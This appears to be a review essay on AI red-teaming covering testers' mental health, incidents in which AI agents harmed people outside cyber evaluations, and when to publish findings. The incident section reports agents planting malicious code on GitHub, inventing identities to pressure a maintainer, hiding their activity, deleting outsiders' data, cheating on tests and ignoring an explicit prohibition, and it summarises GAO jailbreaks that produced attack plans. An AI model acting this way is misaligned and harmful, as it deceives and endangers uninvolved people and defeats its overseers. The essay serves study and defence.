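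Pendse and colleagues have no distress rate for red-teamers, so they cite a survey of 188 content moderators and report that 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. The original survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024), puts that figure at 34.6%. The higher figure seems to come from subtracting the 6.9% of moderators who scored in the healthy range from 100%, which wrongly includes people with only mild symptoms.

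The correct figures are still worrying. In the same survey, 53% scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical distress. A later study by Spence and DeMarco mostly replicated the earlier results among moderators at one international company. Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) reports that just over a quarter of the study's 160 participants had moderate to severe distress.

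These rates can't be applied directly to red-teamers. The survey recruited its 188 moderators through professional networks, social media and colleagues' recommendations, and it had no control group. Moderators may also spend far more time than red-teamers with disturbing material, as they did in *AURA*, but unlike red-teamers they don't have to invent it. Their rates could therefore be too high or too low for red-teamers.

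The survey is more useful for identifying what might help. Moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. But once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. Working conditions may matter a great deal, although a survey taken at one time cannot rule out that distressed people see their colleagues and breaks more negatively.

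### Confidentiality, pay and contracts

Outside red-teamers often lack the kind of support that seems to help moderators. Those who work alone have no colleagues to talk to, and a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from discussing the work with anyone else. Some people keep quiet even without an agreement because they don't want to expose their families to disturbing material. Outside red-teamers may also never learn whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

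Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may cover the flaws a tester finds but not how the tester felt while finding them. If so, testers from different companies could meet to discuss how the work affects them emotionally. This depends on the wording of each agreement, and a freelancer who hopes for another contract may not want to risk a breach. Developers could easily settle the matter by stating in the agreement that testers may discuss their own health and working conditions.

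Confidentiality also makes the problem harder to study. Testers who fear breaking an agreement are less likely to volunteer for an interview. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employers also have reasons not to collect the information themselves, since monitoring testers' well-being can turn into workplace surveillance and bad results could increase the employer's legal liability.

Contract status affects who gets care. A company's own red-teamers may have health benefits and access to counselling, while people on short contracts often have neither. Some outside experts receive free use of the model, job opportunities or prestige instead of money, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Volunteers depend on the organisers for any protection. At the public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023, nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had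 been safe. It may have been, but people also avoid therapists because of stigma or because they don't know the service exists.

Pendse and colleagues propose an organisation for red-teamers modelled on the US actors' union. Actors can qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days, which need not be consecutive. Similar thresholds could help people who move between testing contracts all year, but not a chemist in OpenAI's network who tests models for five hours a year. The chemist probably has benefits through a main job, but any counsellors provided there are unlikely to know anything about red-teaming.

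### Protections borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues look for protections in four professions that share some part of the red-teamer's work.

| Profession | What it shares with red-teaming | Suggested protections |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Taking on a harmful character | Exercises for leaving the role behind, group debriefs, a separate username for testing |
| Therapists | Facing an endless supply of possible harms | A varied mix of projects, training that stresses the purpose of the work |
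| Conflict photographers | Documenting disturbing scenes | Limits on exposure, a personal list of warning signs, rituals before and after work |
| Content moderators | Seeing such material repeatedly | Smaller images, muted sound, peer support, news of what the findings changed |

These are sensible ideas, but Pendse and colleagues cite no trial of any of them with red-teamers. *AURA* has its own recommendations, including better warnings in job descriptions and more flexible support. Workshop participants discussed them, but no employer put them into practice as part of the study.

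Researchers have tested one of the photographers' rituals on other people. The ritual is to imagine a pane of bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. Guides for journalists suggest it, and Pendse and colleagues mention it as an example. In *No Evidence of Protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) had 202 online participants judge 32 images, many of them graphic, as a moderator would. They told about half the participants to imagine the glass.

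Imagining the glass made almost no difference. Anxiety rose from about 9 to 14 in both groups, on a scale from 6 to 24. Over the next five minutes, images came back to mind an average of about nine times for people who had imagined the glass and ten times for those who hadn't. The glass group described these intrusive memories as less vivid and less unwanted, but the difference in distress was not significant. McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending the technique.

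The experiment lasted one session, few participants had worked as moderators, and none had to create the material, so it can't show whether the imaginary glass barrier would help a red-teamer. There is no particular reason to expect it to relieve guilt about a prompt the tester wrote.

Other borrowed ideas have also done badly in trials that McDonough and colleagues review. Showing experienced moderators pleasant pictures during breaks, such as baby animals, increased their stress. Pendse and colleagues also suggest something worryingly similar, which is to remind red-teamers regularly of the creative and positive things people make with AI. Blurring images or removing their colour did not reduce harm in a simulated moderation task, although people in *AURA* who worked long stretches tended to rate blurring as useful. Asking testers which protections they like is therefore not enough to show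 which ones work.

The evidence on counselling is mixed. *Content moderator coping strategies*, another survey of moderators, found that those who sought support from colleagues had less distress, while using wellbeing services made no measurable difference. Middlesex University says a dedicated service made a real difference at the company in the later study. The services may have differed in quality. The most distressed moderators may also have been the most likely to seek counselling, which would make even a good service look ineffective in a survey.

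Exercises that help actors leave a role behind seem best suited to the problem of playing a wrongdoer, and they would be cheap to try. An organiser could randomly assign testers to end their sessions with or without such an exercise, then follow both groups for a few weeks.

### Stress at the AI Security Institute

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that several staff at AISI had taken leave because of stress. It linked the absences to tight testing schedules and alarm about the technology. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") (이, 2026), a Korean news article about the Financial Times report, describes anxiety and burnout among people who study AI's dangers.

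The AISI cases involve professional outside testers of frontier models, a group that the interview studies mostly missed. Taking leave is also a more concrete sign of trouble than a questionnaire score. But the number of cases is given only as "several", and without a rate or figures for comparable government teams, it is unclear whether AISI's absences are unusual. People also often take leave for more than one reason.

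The reported causes are mainly time pressure and fear of what the models can do, rather than disturbing content. Someone who tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack may never see a violent image, but may have very little time to finish and may be frightened by how well the model does. Blurred images and acting exercises would not help with either problem. More staff or earlier access to models could ease the time pressure. The fear is harder to treat, because it may be a reasonable response to the test results, and the tester may be unable to make the developer act on them.

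## Before-and-after measurements of testers' distress

Interviews can show that a tester feels bad, but not how they felt before the work began. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) took measurements from 20 people just before and just after 45 minutes of red-teaming. All 20 were students or graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many people assume that anyone who attended one of these universities, which are called *jibangdae* in derogatory Korean usage, is less able. The participants' task was to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to express that prejudice.

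### How the session worked

The researchers advertised on two Korean online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described times when the stereotype had upset them and filled in a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. The researchers turned away seven people with signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and gave them information about counselling.

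Each participant received $38 for a video session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Anyone could stop early and keep the full payment. The session began with a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming. Participants then answered questionnaires, attacked a chatbot for 45 minutes and answered the questionnaires again. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. Afterwards, participants did a short breathing meditation, were interviewed and debriefed, and received contact details for free counselling.

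| Measure | Scale | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | One rating from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative mood | Ratings of emotions from 1 to 5 | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | 10 items, each from 0 to 6 | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's own group) | 14 items, each from 1 to 5 | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | 10 items, each from 1 to 5 | No significant change | 0.27 |
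| Positive mood | Ratings of emotions from 1 to 5 | No significant change | Under 0.1 |

An effect size expresses a change relative to how much people differ. In this study it is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a measure of how widely they were spread:

*d* = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

If the changes follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.08 means that about 86% of people became more distressed, and one of 0.47 means that about 68% came to think less of their group. An effect size doesn't measure how distressed anyone became. An average rise of five points out of 100 would give an effect size of 1 if the standard deviation of the changes were five points.

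The study had only 20 people, so the true effect on distress could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. It is fairly safe to conclude that distress rose, but the size of the rise is unclear. The fall in collective self-esteem is much less certain, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and a borderline result is easier to get by chance when a study tests six main measures.

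Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have protected their view of themselves while their view of the group got worse. This is possible, but individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and the study was too small to distinguish a fall of that size from no change. The gap between 0.47 and 0.27 is too small to support the explanation.

### Hurt and pride

The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's remarks instead of contesting them. Others felt hurt and tense, feared their future might not turn out well, or felt ashamed.

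Several participants took the insults as a sign of what people secretly think. One said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from so many people's writing. This belief could help explain why awareness of stigma rose. Some found the replies funny at first, but less so as they became more realistic.

Failed attacks could also distress testers, though some were relieved when the chatbot refused. One participant never got the chatbot to say anything discriminatory but felt ashamed of having to keep presenting *jibangdae* students as inferior in order to try. Another felt guilty about inventing experiences of discrimination, the kind of feeling researchers worry could lead to moral injury.

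Even so, 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. These 14 may not include any of the five who had worrying reactions, but one person can have both responses. One of the five was hurt by the chatbot's replies and also proud of having completed the attack.

Participants also described a greater sense of agency. They were used to relying on chatbots for help and had never thought of attacking one. Many were surprised by how easily their attacks on the chatbot worked, and said they would treat its answers more critically. Some planned to follow AI legislation or wanted schools to teach children about the risks. They also welcomed a rare chance to talk openly about a prejudice that is awkward to discuss in Korea. One participant said of the process that "these wounds have to accumulate for AI to become more ethically robust", a generous view that depends on developers using the results.

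The evidence for these gains is weaker than the evidence for distress, because no questionnaire measured agency. Participants described it to the research team that had just taught them that red-teaming makes AI safer, so some may have exaggerated out of politeness. Still, participants in research on painful subjects often report both distress and satisfaction. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about a quarter of adults in trauma studies reported distress from taking part, and says that most participants in such research find it worthwhile.

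### What 20 people and one session leave open

Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of people attacking a stereotype about their own group from the effect of doing a tiring task. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating tended to have larger rises in negative mood (a correlation of 0.54). A better design would randomly assign some people from regional universities to attack a stereotype about another group, and would also have graduates of Seoul universities attack the *jibangdae* stereotype.

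Participants filled in the second set of questionnaires before the meditation and the debriefing, so the scores can't show whether either helped. Nobody measured distress again that evening or a month later. No participant reported lasting distress to the researchers, which is mildly reassuring, but people often don't report such things. A professional tester might do this work for weeks, and might get used to it or become steadily more distressed.

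The choice of participants could bias the results in either direction. Excluding people with signs of hyperarousal probably made the task look safer. In *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, young people with severe trauma symptoms found participation more distressing than others did. But Kim and colleagues looked for people whom the stereotype had already upset, which may have made the average reaction stronger. They also studied only one stereotype in one country, and prejudice about race or religion could affect testers differently.

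### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, 324 US crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attacks on the company's early chatbots. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that these attackers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, but it gives no figures for this.

The published mood scores come from 15 people who read and rated finished conversations. Pendse and colleagues describe this as a survey of red-teamers, which makes it sound more relevant than it is. The reviewers returned 49 questionnaires, rating each feeling from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "ashamed" 0.24, compared with 1.73 for "attentive" and 0.92 for "inspired".

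These averages could hide a few bad experiences. Four "very upset" answers and 45 "not at all" answers would give an average of about 0.33. The reviewers answered only after the work, so their answers can't be compared with how they felt before it, and anyone who had quit in distress would be missing. One comment was "Happy to do more of these", and the researchers sent the survey on the same Slack channel they used to give instructions, so people who hoped for more work had a reason to sound cheerful.

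If the difference between the two studies is real, the severity of the content is unlikely to explain it. Anthropic's workers dealt with violence and hate speech, which most people would consider worse than snobbery about universities. The realism of the replies may matter more, because participants in the Korean study tended to judge humanlike replies as more harmful, and the 2022 models were far weaker than the ones they used.

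Choice of topic is a more promising explanation. Ganguli and colleagues told attackers to stay within their own limits and let them avoid any subject. Reviewers could also preview a conversation and skip it. Kim and colleagues let participants choose the chatbot and the method of attack, but the subject was always the stereotype about their own universities.

Testers' personal connection to the material probably also affects their distress. Attacks on Anthropic's models often involved discrimination, but about four in five of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey were white and a similar share were heterosexual, so many were presumably writing about groups they did not belong to. Ganguli and colleagues collected the data anonymously and could not check whether workers had written attacks about their own groups. In the Korean study, one participant had never considered stereotypes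 in AI very dangerous until she had to deal with one about herself. Participants who were more satisfied with their university also had smaller rises in distress.

The interviews make personal connection the most convincing of these explanations, but the studies also differ in country, pay, the participants' role and how the researchers measured mood. An experiment could separate the effects of choice and personal connection by randomly varying whether testers choose their topic and whether it concerns their own group.

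### Shocking a virtual person

The case that red-teaming can harm testers rests partly on the virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had 34 people shock a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a word test. Of the 23 who saw and heard her protest, 12 said they had wanted to stop and six did. Their average heart rate rose from 70 to 78 beats a minute. The rules required them to count silence as a wrong answer, and when she failed to answer near the end, they waited a median of 23 seconds before doing so.

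The other 11 people received her answers only as text. They waited a median of seven seconds, and all of them gave every shock. Their average heart rate rose at first, then returned almost to its starting level.

Pendse and colleagues cite the text group as evidence that harming a text-only character is stressful, if less so, but the support is thin. Skin measurements showed a response around the shocks, but each shock came with a loud buzz that may have caused it, and the group reported no significant increase in physical signs of stress. The text-only character also never protested, so the weaker reaction could have come from the lack of protest, the use of text or both. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what effect written protests would have had.

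The virtual experiment is only loosely comparable to red-teaming. A chatbot that produces an insult usually shows no sign of suffering, and in the Korean study the chatbot insulted the tester's own group. The experiment is more relevant to testers who have to threaten or abuse a character that begs them to stop, especially if the character has a voice and a face.

A sense of purpose might reduce the stress. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, repeated the experiment with 40 male students. Beforehand, some listed good things about science and the rest listed good things about being a student. Reported stress rose by 15.8 points in the science group and 28.7 in the other. The science group also hesitated longer before the last two shocks, so they still cared about the character. The smaller rise in stress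 fits with the Korean participants who said a sense of mission kept them going. But the difference between the groups was only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Recruiting the people a harm affects

Kim and colleagues argue that people who have experienced a prejudice can find forms of it that others miss. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in certain neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The participant asked the chatbot to play such a parent gossiping about a tutor after an interview, and it produced a series of contemptuous remarks. If such knowledge improves the tests, the people best able to spot a harm may also be the ones testing hurts most.

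The Korean study had no outsiders, so it can't show whether insiders are better at the job. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison at Google DeepMind. People were asked to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by race and gender. Members of the targeted group made half the attacks and got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of them. Outsiders made the other half and succeeded in 29%, which was not a significant difference.

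Insiders did differ from outsiders when judging the results, flagging hate speech in 50% of conversations compared with 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, too close to establish a difference. People targeted by a remark have a strong claim to decide whether it is hateful, though flagging more conversations doesn't prove better judgement. Weidinger and colleagues studied prejudices that most Americans know well. Insiders may have more of an advantage as attackers when the prejudice is less familiar to outsiders.

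Outsiders could write the attacks while insiders judge the replies. Insiders would then no longer have to write insults about themselves, but they would still have to read them. It isn't clear how much this would help. Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in producing harmful material carries special risks, while Ganguli and colleagues treated reviewing as the potentially riskier job. Neither team compared writing with reviewing directly.

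AI can also write the attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapted instructions from several human exercises, including the Korean one, for an automated attacker. The wording affected how often the attacks succeeded, so people who know a prejudice well might still help by writing the instructions. They would not have to compose the insults, but anyone who checked the results would still have to read some.

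Changing what counts as success would take few resources. In the Korean study, participants succeeded when the chatbot demeaned their group. Kim and colleagues propose also giving testers credit for finding replies that counter the prejudice well. Developers could use these replies, since participants complained that the chatbots kept repeating the same few safe answers.

Keeping affected people away from the work would protect some of them but overrule the many who want to do it. Recruiting them creates a risk that managers will assign them the worst material because they belong to a particular group. Developers can reduce this risk by paying for lived experience as expertise and letting people turn down a topic without losing other work.

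## Incident reports: harm to people outside the test

When someone tests a chatbot, its replies reach only the tester and perhaps a few reviewers, all of whom agreed to do the work. An agent can also run code, create accounts and send messages. If its test environment has internet access, it can affect people who don't know about the test. This happened in July 2026 at AISI, an outside evaluator that developers trust with their strongest models.

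### Fake identities on GitHub

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a target such as protected data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Both choices were common practice.

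In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none.

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so these were not 19 separate incidents. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did so. GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind, according to CyberScoop. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, but earlier agents had made this easier for later ones, so the rate is a poor estimate of how often it would happen in a fresh test.

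In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would reach everyone who uses the software. The agent proposed a change containing the malicious code and researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it then invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

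The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. The agent also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI says these attempts also failed, but that several came close to succeeding and their failure depended on people being vigilant.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so some of the activity could have gone on for up to three days. AISI told GitHub, helped it remove what the agents had left behind, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties.

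In August, AISI had found no evidence of real-world harm. By October, AISI (2026) stated that "no real-world harm was caused". Further checks may justify the stronger wording, but both statements rely on a narrow idea of harm. The maintainer had to deal with pressure from invented people, and GitHub had to help clean up. Maintainers who go through this may also trust newcomers less, which matters because open-source projects depend on contributions from strangers.

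### How far the set-up was to blame

AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Both problems are easy to fix, but they do not fully explain what happened, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

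The severity surprised AISI, though it had some warning. A week before the alert, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In April it had described an agent in one of its closed test environments that identified the organisation testing it and one of the human operators. These findings were a good reason to reconsider open internet access, even though cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger.

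In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI later tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. Even with 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

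They then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". This stopped most attacks, but the model still attacked in three of 25 samples, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Evaluators would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where a model might follow it more reliably. Still, the result suggests that a clear prohibition helps a great deal but is not enough when the agent can reach real people.

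### Attacks during developers' own tests

AISI's disclosure followed several from developers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, they also got into other outside systems, including those of a Modal Labs customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents from the company's pre-release tests. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

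Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. An outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error left them connected, although Claude was told in its prompts that it was offline. A similar error affected Irregular, an outside firm testing OpenAI's models. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which one of the models exploited a real website because the site shared its name with a fictional target. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. AISI, by contrast, had given its agents the access it intended, so it had to change its rules as well as check its settings.

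Incident reports also miss cases that nobody notices. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. It found a fourth, from January, only after gathering more transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic, but few outside evaluators could search on that scale, and one with poor monitoring could report no incidents because it had missed them.

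First explanations can be wrong too. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. In September the company withdrew that judgement, concluding that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue the task. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 finally stopped when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, but in AISI's replays it continued despite statements that it was. The two teams replayed different incidents and worded the evidence differently, so it is hard to tell what would reliably stop the model.

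Outside review could help, but the developer may control what the reviewers examine. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious agent activity, and on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, later wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they did not review the June decision. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

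Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the developers' disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI's incident makes that less plausible, because AISI sells no models and had to admit its own mistakes.

### Consent and liability

A red-teamer can read a consent form and refuse the work, and in ordinary security testing the owner of a system agrees in advance to what the testers may attack. But AISI could not have asked the GitHub maintainer for permission, because it did not know whom the agent would choose. It could only tell people afterwards, which let them protect themselves but did not replace consent. An evaluator therefore has to limit, before the test starts, whom an agent can reach.

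Legal responsibility is harder to assign because one organisation trains the model, another may build the test environment, and a third may run the test with the developer's safeguards switched off. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". A court might consider that admission, but might also ask why the developer supplied a model that would attack strangers. The victim would first have to learn who was behind the fake accounts, and would probably depend on the evaluator to tell them.

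According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such testing. If they are right, the Act might not apply to an attack on someone outside the test, even if it would apply to the same attack by a released model. A fine would not by itself compensate anyone whose data an agent had deleted.

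Developers are also tightening their rules. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI said in August that it would review its procedures for third-party testing. Stricter rules are sensible after so many incidents, but they also give developers more control over the people who are supposed to check their work, and small teams may be unable to afford the required security.

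### Realism against safety

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for roughly two months after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designed them, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Towards the end of the pause, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. An accident in one test can therefore reduce what outsiders learn about other models, and the count of 19 actions doesn't include this effect.

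In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI's hacking abilities. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, limiting its permissions and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards, which fits the three attacks that went ahead despite an explicit prohibition.

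*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity work, as saying that an air gap "isn't optional anymore". An air-gapped test runs on machines with no physical connection to the internet or to other systems. This would protect people outside the test far better than monitoring. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned against relying on detection after the fact.

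AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. An agent without those tools may look less capable than it is, so reporting that a sealed-off model failed could give false reassurance. But agents can download tools without being able to contact maintainers on GitHub. An evaluator can provide the tools inside the test, or allow connections only to approved sites, and lose little realism. AISI already used such controls in its other evaluations, and now requires a reason for granting internet access instead of allowing it by default.

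Imitating people and the wider internet convincingly is much harder. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In separate simulated scenarios, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the replays, but this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its behaviour. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own simulation, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

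Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously. In the real incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated and attacked them. A model's statement that nobody real is involved is therefore weak evidence that it would behave better if real people were involved. Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a simulation harder to interpret.

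The live test did reveal something that safer tests had missed. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. But evaluators now know what to look for and can build simulations around it, so the finding doesn't justify repeating the experiment on strangers. AISI has continued to test models on difficult targets. In December it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network whose designers had not planted a way in (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

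A simulated network cannot show how a real person would respond to an agent's lies. To study that, evaluators could recruit programmers to maintain a project on a private copy of a code-sharing site, and tell them that some contributors might be AI agents without saying which ones or when. The programmers would have to be paid and would probably be more suspicious than usual, but they would have agreed to take part.

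## Disclosure decisions: when publishing a finding creates risk

A test that affects nobody outside the lab can still lead to harm later if its results help an attacker. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from true information that could cause or enable harm if it spreads. By this definition, testers create a hazard as soon as they save a working attack, even if they never publish it.

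The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has countless options and doesn't know which would work best, so pointing out the best one saves them a long search. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his categories help describe a finding but aren't enough to decide whether to publish it.

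### Four things a campaign can leak

| What leaks | Who could use it | How long it stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak | Anyone with access to the model, skilled or not | Until the developer blocks it and its close variants |
| Dangerous content the model produced | People who want to do harm and lack some of the knowledge | As long as the facts hold, possibly decades |
| The fact that a model can do something dangerous | Skilled attackers, governments and rival developers | Until it is common knowledge, perhaps months |
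| The test questions | Developers who train on them, and attackers looking for the difficult steps | As a test, they may never recover |

A published jailbreak can save an attacker a lot of time. The universal jailbreak that took AISI's expert only 10 minutes relied on a publicly known weakness, though that system was also less well defended than the later one.

If a transcript contains working instructions, they will be just as useful after the developer fixes the model. How much they help depends on what the reader already knows. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A scientist may be missing only one step, and a passage that looks harmless to a general editor could supply it, so specialists should do the redacting.

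It is hard to justify keeping dangerous abilities secret, because the public has the strongest claim to know what a model can do. Secrecy also delays attackers for less time here, because open models eventually catch up and attackers can then discover the same abilities themselves.

Leaked test questions mostly damage later tests. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, noted in 2024 that evaluation datasets can leak into a model's training data. A model trained on the questions may refuse those exact requests but answer reworded versions, so the test makes it look safer than it is. A good set of biology questions also reveals the steps experts consider hardest, which is an attention hazard.

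### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary customers and tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced usable plans in under 12 hours each. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

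GAO published the names of the four chatbots, the two scenarios and the time the tests took. It withheld the jailbreak techniques and labelled the published results A to D, so readers cannot tell which chatbot produced which plan. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO also redacted specific results to prevent misuse and gave its findings to the companies on request.

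The information in the plans was not new, but GAO says the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. An attacker would have gained that selection and assembly. GAO's result is therefore a good reason to reject the defence people sometimes give for publishing a chatbot's dangerous output, that it is all on the internet anyway.

The tests also give weak evidence about how long jailbreaks last. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the tests, the consultant Brinsa (2026) says the investigators began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four chatbots. The investigators succeeded only when they improvised follow-ups to each chatbot's answers.

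If this is typical, general methods keep working after exact prompts stop. A tester who withholds the prompt but explains the method may then be publishing the more dangerous information. But four tests are weak evidence, and some of the prewritten prompts may never have worked on these chatbots.

Withholding the techniques was sensible, but it leaves the public unable to reconcile OpenAI's account with GAO's. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is less than 1%, yet GAO judged that ChatGPT had supplied a viable plan. Those three responses may have been enough, the plan may have come from many answers that were each acceptable alone, or GAO and OpenAI may have applied different standards. OpenAI can find out from the full conversations, which the public can't see.

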